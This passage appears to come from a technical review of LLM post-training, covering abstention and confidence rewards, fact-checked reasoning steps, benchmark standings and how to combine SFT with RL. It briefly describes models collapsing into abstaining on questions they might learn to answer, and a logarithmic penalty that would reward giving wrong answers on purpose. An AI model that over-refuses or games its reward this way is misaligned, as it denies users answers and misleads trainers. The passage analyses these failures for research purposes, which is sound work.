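The model may learn to abstain too early. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, GRPO makes abstaining more likely whenever wrong attempts outnumber right ones, even if the model might have learned to answer reliably with more practice. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a question, it stops learning from that question. *KARL* (2026) describes training runs in which fixed rewards of this kind made models collapse into abstaining. Wei and colleagues' models didn't collapse, but on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four tests, Qwen without documents abstained on 91% of questions after training, and its right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

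Shi and colleagues kept rewards of 1 and 0 but replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares ordinary RL with RL on this mixture. The last row averages five tests of solvable mathematics problems.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, word problems by people | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% |
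| Refusals, problems altered by o3-mini | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% |
| Accuracy, solvable problems | 52.8% → 50.0% | 53.4% → 49.8% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

Losing two to four points of accuracy is a small drawback for such a change in mathematics. The fourth and smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training problems. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, accuracy on solvable ones fell by about 10 points for two of the larger models.

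The factual row is harder to interpret, because that test contained only unanswerable questions. A model that refused every factual question would score 100%, and the researchers didn't check whether the models still answered ordinary ones. The reward also doesn't discourage guessing on solvable problems that the model can't solve, because "I don't know" earns 0 there, the same as a wrong answer. The model therefore learns to spot defective problems but not to admit that a sound one is too hard.

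### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

A model can also give its best answer and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this by subtracting a penalty, known as the Brier score, from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and q is the confidence the model states, between 0 and 1. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

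p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

Some penalties for bad confidence estimates would reward a model for giving wrong answers on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct, reported with 60% confidence, earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence earns 0.

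Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
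| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RL with the confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RL made the model's confidence less accurate on other tasks but more accurate on the task it practised, mainly because the model answered correctly more often there. The confidence term almost eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and halved it on the others, while lowering accuracy by less than a point. The main drawback is that answers on the trained task grew from 92 tokens to 249, because the model reasoned about its own uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without that reasoning, answers took 113 tokens and the calibration error was still only 0.09.

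When the team trained on mathematics instead, they also tried starting with a short SFT stage on 500 examples of written reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration on other subjects but lowered accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%, perhaps because the model forgot some of what it knew.

A model that states its confidence still gives the same false answers with a number attached, and someone has to decide below what confidence to ignore an answer. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is also large, and the trained models sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true.

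### Rewarding supported steps

Neither abstention nor confidence deals with the invented river lengths, because both depend only on the final answer. That requires checking the steps.

Li and Ng had a checking model compare each sentence of an attempt with passages from Wikipedia and score it +1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. They added the average score to the reward for the answer. They also gave contradicted sentences a negative advantage even in successful attempts, and supported sentences a positive advantage even in failed ones. In the example of the rivers, the correct "yes" would become more likely and the two false lengths less likely.

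They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions checked in this way and 8,000 mathematics problems with the ordinary reward. The model's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. These gains are over the base model, so ordinary RL would have produced some of them. The researchers compared their method directly with ordinary RL (GRPO) on HaluEval and MATH-500, and their method scored higher throughout training. It needs reliable reference texts for every question it checks. When they used 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000, the model became worse at mathematics.

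The KnowRL method of Ren, Qiao and colleagues counts the claims in a model's reasoning that Wikipedia supports. A correct answer earns +2. A wrong answer earns −1 plus a bonus of up to 1, which reaches its maximum at 15 supported claims. Because the bonus applies only to wrong answers, a correct answer reached through false steps still earns the full +2, so the method doesn't address the problem the researchers describe. It also doesn't subtract anything for unsupported claims.

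On a distilled seven-billion-parameter model, SFT followed by this RL modestly raised accuracy, from 1.9% to 4.6% on SimpleQA and from 11.2% to 13.9% on a Chinese version. Most of the gain came from the SFT. After the same SFT, adding the bonus to a reward for correct answers raised accuracy by half a percentage point on SimpleQA and a tenth of a point on the Chinese version. Scores on AIME 2025 fell from 16.7% to 13.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

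### Where current models stand

Reasoning models improved a great deal on hard factual questions in 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark whose main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counted as zero. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In a late 2026 edition of the company's ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.

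Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score because it abstains more. With a score of 46, Claude Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left about 10% without a full answer. Gemini 4 Carbon isn't among the top three for accuracy, so it must have answered at most 66% correctly and no more than about 12% wrongly. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) likewise reports that benchmarks showed it to be the frontier model least likely to hallucinate.

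Such rankings can't show how much of the improvement came from RL, since the models also differ in size, pretraining and every later stage of training. They show that a model can reason at length and still decline to answer when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis also publishes a separate hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows a lot, because a model that can answer few questions can still achieve one by declining almost all the others. In an earlier ranking from 2026, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that doesn't reason at length.

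## Should the two methods be combined, and in what order?

Developers of reasoning models usually apply SFT first and RL second, and some repeat the cycle, as DeepSeek did for R1. Jiang and colleagues call the supervised stage essential when a model doesn't know the task or can't produce enough correct answers on its own. Deciding how much SFT to do is harder, because the checkpoint that scores best after SFT is often not the one that does best after RL.

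### What the supervised stage supplies

SFT gives RL more correct attempts to reinforce. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts includes a correct one only about 8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸). If SFT raises the success rate to 20%, about 83% of groups include a correct attempt (1 − 0.8⁸).

SFT also teaches the model to put its answer in the format the checker requires and to finish within the length limit. A correct solution that misses either requirement gets no reward. RL failed this way in Chu and colleagues' card game when they skipped SFT. RL worked for R1-Zero without a supervised stage, but the model's reasoning was hard to read.

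How much a model needs SFT depends on what it can already do. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained two base models with RL alone, with SFT alone on 889,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, and with both. Llama3.2-3B solved 2.1% of their mathematics problems at the start. RL alone raised this to 3.0%, SFT alone to 67.7%, and SFT followed by the same kind of RL to 68.7%. Qwen2.5-7B could learn from RL straight away, but the team estimated that RL alone would level off at 74.3% however long training lasted. SFT alone took it to 76.9%, and SFT followed by RL to 78.1%. Adding RL after SFT gained only about a point in both models, so most of the improvement came from imitating R1, which had learned through RL.

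### Why a high SFT score can mislead

How much RL can improve a checkpoint depends on how many problems it solves at least sometimes, which pass@k measures when k is large. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy may therefore not be the best one to start from. Suppose checkpoint A always solves half of the training problems and never solves the rest, while checkpoint B solves every problem 30% of the time. A has the higher pass@1, 50% against 30%, but each group of eight attempts at a problem is either all correct or all wrong, which gives GRPO no training signal. With B, 94% of the groups are mixed, so RL can improve the model on every problem.

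In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025; not the Kang team cited in earlier sections) studied how well a model's score after SFT predicts its score after RL. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base in many different ways on model-written traces, then trained each resulting model with GRPO, using 16 attempts per problem. They averaged the scores over seven mathematics benchmarks. The experiments used more than a million GPU hours. In one set of Llama runs, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

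Repeated epochs were one reason a better SFT score did not always lead to a better score after RL. Mistral's SFT score kept rising for four passes over the same traces, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. Eight epochs took four times the compute of two and gave a better SFT score, but a visibly worse score after RL. In most experiments, though, two epochs over half the examples gave better results than one epoch over all of them, both before and after RL. The harm came from heavier repetition, in some runs combined with a higher learning rate. On MATH-500, Llama models trained on more varied, unrepeated data scored 5 points lower after SFT than models trained on repeated data, but about 6 points higher after RL.

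SFT scores were also misleading for short examples. The shortest traces in these collections have around 700 tokens, and one works out how long an 18-metre train takes to cross a bridge. They resemble what the models already write, so SFT on them raises scores quickly. After RL, however, models trained on the shortest traces did clearly worse than models trained on a random selection. Kang and colleagues suggest that these easy examples teach little of the reasoning that harder problems require. This is a problem for developers who choose SFT data by how closely it resembles the model's own output.

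For Qwen3-4B-Base, by contrast, SFT followed by RL usually scored no better than RL alone, and sometimes clearly worse, even though SFT itself raised the score substantially. Only SFT training sets that included the longest traces improved the final result. A supervised stage can therefore be wasted effort even when it raises the score. In this case, pretraining may have already given the model most of what SFT usually adds.

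Pass@64 and validation loss predicted the results after RL better than pass@1 did. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the measurement ranks the models in the same order as their results after RL.

| What differed between SFT runs | Model | Pass@1 | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs and number of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Epochs and number of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
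| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The lower two rows have no validation loss because it can't fairly compare models trained on different kinds of example. Each model is better at predicting the kind it was trained on.

When SFT was the only stage, validation loss was a poor guide to when to stop training, because it also rises when a model converges on one way of writing solutions. The reduced variety matters little if training ends with SFT, but if RL follows, it has fewer different attempts to choose between.

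These correlations are less certain than they look, because each row covers only 10 to 17 models. Kang and colleagues also left Qwen3 out of this test, since its final scores hardly differed. Measuring pass@64 takes at least 64 attempts per problem, but that requires much less compute than an RL run, which took up to five days.

### RL after SFT on wrong solutions

If the supervised stage only has to prepare a model for RL, the solutions may not need to be correct. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) tested this on OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter base model, using the human-written solutions of GSM8K. The researchers first sorted the model's own mistakes into six types, such as choosing the wrong operation, leaving out a step or using a number that isn't in the problem. A program then inserted one such mistake into a correct solution and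 carried it through to the answer. In Ana's problem, "4 × 3 = 12" might become "5 × 3 = 15", followed by "20 − 15 = 5".

The researchers varied the type of mistake, its position, and the share of corrupted solutions, from 10% to 100%. They also varied whether the steps, the final answer or both were wrong. Including one set of correct solutions for comparison, this made 361 versions of the training data. After SFT on each version, they applied GRPO with the original problems and correct answers, so none of the corrupted data was used to compute the reward. The table shows the share of test problems solved at least once in two attempts.

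| Supervised stage | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K solutions, all corrupted (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight short examples with wrong sums | – | 69.3% |

After RL, the average score at every level of corruption was within half a point of the score reached when SFT used correct solutions. The worst version solved almost nothing after SFT, but no version was more than 1.8 points behind after RL.

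For the last row, Misra and colleagues replaced the GSM8K solutions with eight three-line examples that showed the required layout and little else. One of them gave the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. RL worked better after these examples than after any version of the GSM8K solutions, including the correct ones. The researchers conclude that the model learns the form of an answer from SFT and then finds the reasoning through RL.

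An answer's form is especially important under their scoring, which counts an answer only if it follows a particular marker. The model trained with RL alone solved 80% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, less than 10 percentage points behind the others, so it mainly lacked reliability.

The eight examples and the GSM8K solutions also differ in how much training they involve. Four epochs over eight examples, in batches of four, take eight updates, while four epochs over about 7,000 solutions take about 7,000. The longer stage may have reduced the variety of the model's attempts, as heavy repetition did for Mistral, or the human-written solutions may have been a poor starting point for RL regardless of how long the model trained on them. An experiment with eight GSM8K solutions would help to separate these explanations.

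Using a small model let the researchers test so many versions, but it also limits what the results show. GSM8K is easy enough that OLMo-2-1B solved 22% of the problems in one attempt at the start. RL can repair what SFT has damaged only if some attempts still succeed, and on much harder problems the model may need correct solutions to learn from. The researchers scored only final answers, so the repaired models may still reach some of them through faulty steps. They also report almost no correlation between scores before and after RL, which is unsurprising because nearly all the final scores are close to 60%. This finding can't show the effect of repetition, because every SFT run lasted four epochs.

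### Problems on which every attempt fails

Even after SFT, a model will fail some problems in every attempt, and GRPO can't learn from those. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, found that RL helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than SFT did on problems it could already solve fairly often. SFT helped more on problems it had failed eight times out of eight, but it also made the model fail some easier ones that it used to solve. Their method, ReLIFT, therefore alternates between the two:

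1. The model attempts each problem in a batch several times, and GRPO updates it as usual.
2. If every attempt at a problem fails, the program stores that problem with a worked solution from elsewhere, provided the solution's final answer is correct.
3. Once there are enough stored problems to fill a batch, the model gets one SFT update on them. An extra term in the loss discourages it from becoming too certain of its tokens.
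4. RL then continues until the store fills up again.

SFT updates are frequent at first and become rarer as the model improves. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions. Ma and colleagues say human experts could write them instead, but they didn't test this. ReLIFT used 8,640 solutions, compared with 46,000 for their ordinary SFT run. Accuracy fell when they filled the store with easier problems.

In their experiments, ReLIFT did better than SFT followed by RL, but the comparison was probably unfair. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in widely used training software. The more serious one made the program compute the updates for a whole batch but apply only those from the first part. This bug weakened the SFT runs against which several methods of mixing SFT with RL were compared, while the mixed methods ran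 on other software. Here are both teams' average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same six benchmarks.

| Training | Ma and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 49.0% | 53.8% |
| SFT, then RL | 50.8% | 58.9% |
| ReLIFT | 52.6% | 50.5% |

With the software corrected, even SFT alone scored higher than ReLIFT. The gap was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 43.7% on five benchmarks after SFT followed by RL, and 15.6% after ReLIFT. About 60% of its attempts earned a reward at the start of RL when SFT came first, while the share never exceeded 30% in 500 updates of ReLIFT. ReLIFT has to teach the model the basics and refine them at the same time, and RL contributes little while nearly every attempt fails.

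ReLIFT could still be useful despite these results. It needed less than a fifth as many solutions, and nobody has tried it on a model that has already had a full supervised stage, where it could focus on the remaining problems. Limozin and colleagues also couldn't confirm exactly how Ma and colleagues ran their SFT comparison. The bugs may have affected other research too. Kang and colleagues used one of the same software packages, though the more serious bug occurs only with certain memory-saving settings.

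Another approach to hard problems is to reward a model for taking the same steps as an expert. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, divide each worked solution into steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasons in its own words, and then writes the next step. A program compares that step with the expert's and ignores the reasoning before it:

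reward = 2M / T

Here M is the number of characters in matching stretches of text, and T is the total number of characters in the two steps. A badly formatted step earns −1. GRPO uses these rewards as usual. Some attempts match the expert more closely than others, so the model can learn from a group of attempts even if none would lead to the right answer.

The weakness of this reward is that it measures wording. If the expert's step is "20 − 12 = 8", the wrong step "20 − 12 = 7" matches it in 10 of 11 characters and scores 20/22, or 0.91, while the correct step "Change: 8" scores only 0.20. The method is less strict than SFT because the model can reason freely between steps, but the steps themselves still have to resemble the expert's.

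Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 difficult problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows its average score on four sets of competition-level mathematics problems.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| SFT on R1's full reasoning | 16.6% |
| RL from outcome rewards | 24.5% |
| SFT on R1's final solutions, then RL | 17.4% |
| Step rewards | 26.9% |
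| Step rewards, then RL | 28.3% |

(The paper gives 27.6% for step rewards alone, but the seven scores behind that figure average 26.9%.) The best result is less than four points above the untrained model, and some of the scores come from single attempts at the 30 problems of one year's AIME. More strikingly, RL couldn't make up for the damage done by SFT. This may be partly because the starting model had already been instruction-tuned. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, SFT on the same collection of problems raised the base model Llama3.2-3B from 2.1% to 24.2%.

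Deng and colleagues also applied step rewards to software repair, using 5,000 solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When told which files to edit, the model fixed 14.8% of the faults, up from 5.8% before training. They didn't test human-written solutions on either task. In principle the method suits them, because the model does the searching that human writers leave out of their solutions. But the method needs solutions that divide cleanly into steps, and many human-written ones skip steps or differ in style.

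### When to stop SFT

Developers should usually stop SFT earlier if RL will follow. For a few thousand long traces, 8 to 16 epochs are a reasonable start when SFT is the last stage, but Mistral's final score after RL stopped improving beyond two epochs of SFT. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that many epochs help when SFT is used alone, while earlier checkpoints can be better starting points for RL.

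Ding and colleagues offer a more precise rule, based on validation loss. They started RL from checkpoints throughout SFT and estimated the highest score each could reach. The best starting points usually had a validation loss within 2% of the minimum. For one set of easy traces, the best point came slightly later, when the loss had risen by up to 10%. Training far beyond that sharply reduced what RL could add. Switching to RL too early also lowered the estimated limit. With 889,000 traces, it was 80.7% for an early switch, compared with 84.0% for a switch after the loss had levelled off. All of this work used traces from DeepSeek-R1, so the rule may not hold for human-written solutions.

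Smaller experiments show why a fixed number of epochs can't replace such measurements. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) compared one to five epochs of SFT for models that navigate computer screens. The model trained for one epoch began RL with the lowest reward but ended with the highest. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), a model with three billion parameters also performed noticeably worse after RL when RL started from the last SFT checkpoint instead of an earlier one. By contrast, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that RL became much more effective after 2,000 SFT updates and remained effective with longer SFT.

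A developer can save several checkpoints, discard any that has both lower accuracy and higher validation loss than another, and compare the rest by pass@64 on problems like those planned for RL. With enough computing power, it is worth running RL from the best two or three and also from the model before SFT, since most SFT did not help Qwen3-4B-Base. According to *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), practitioners often have to start RL from several checkpoints to find the right one. Very short trial runs are an unreliable way to choose a checkpoint, because the model that improves fastest at the start of RL may not finish with the highest score.
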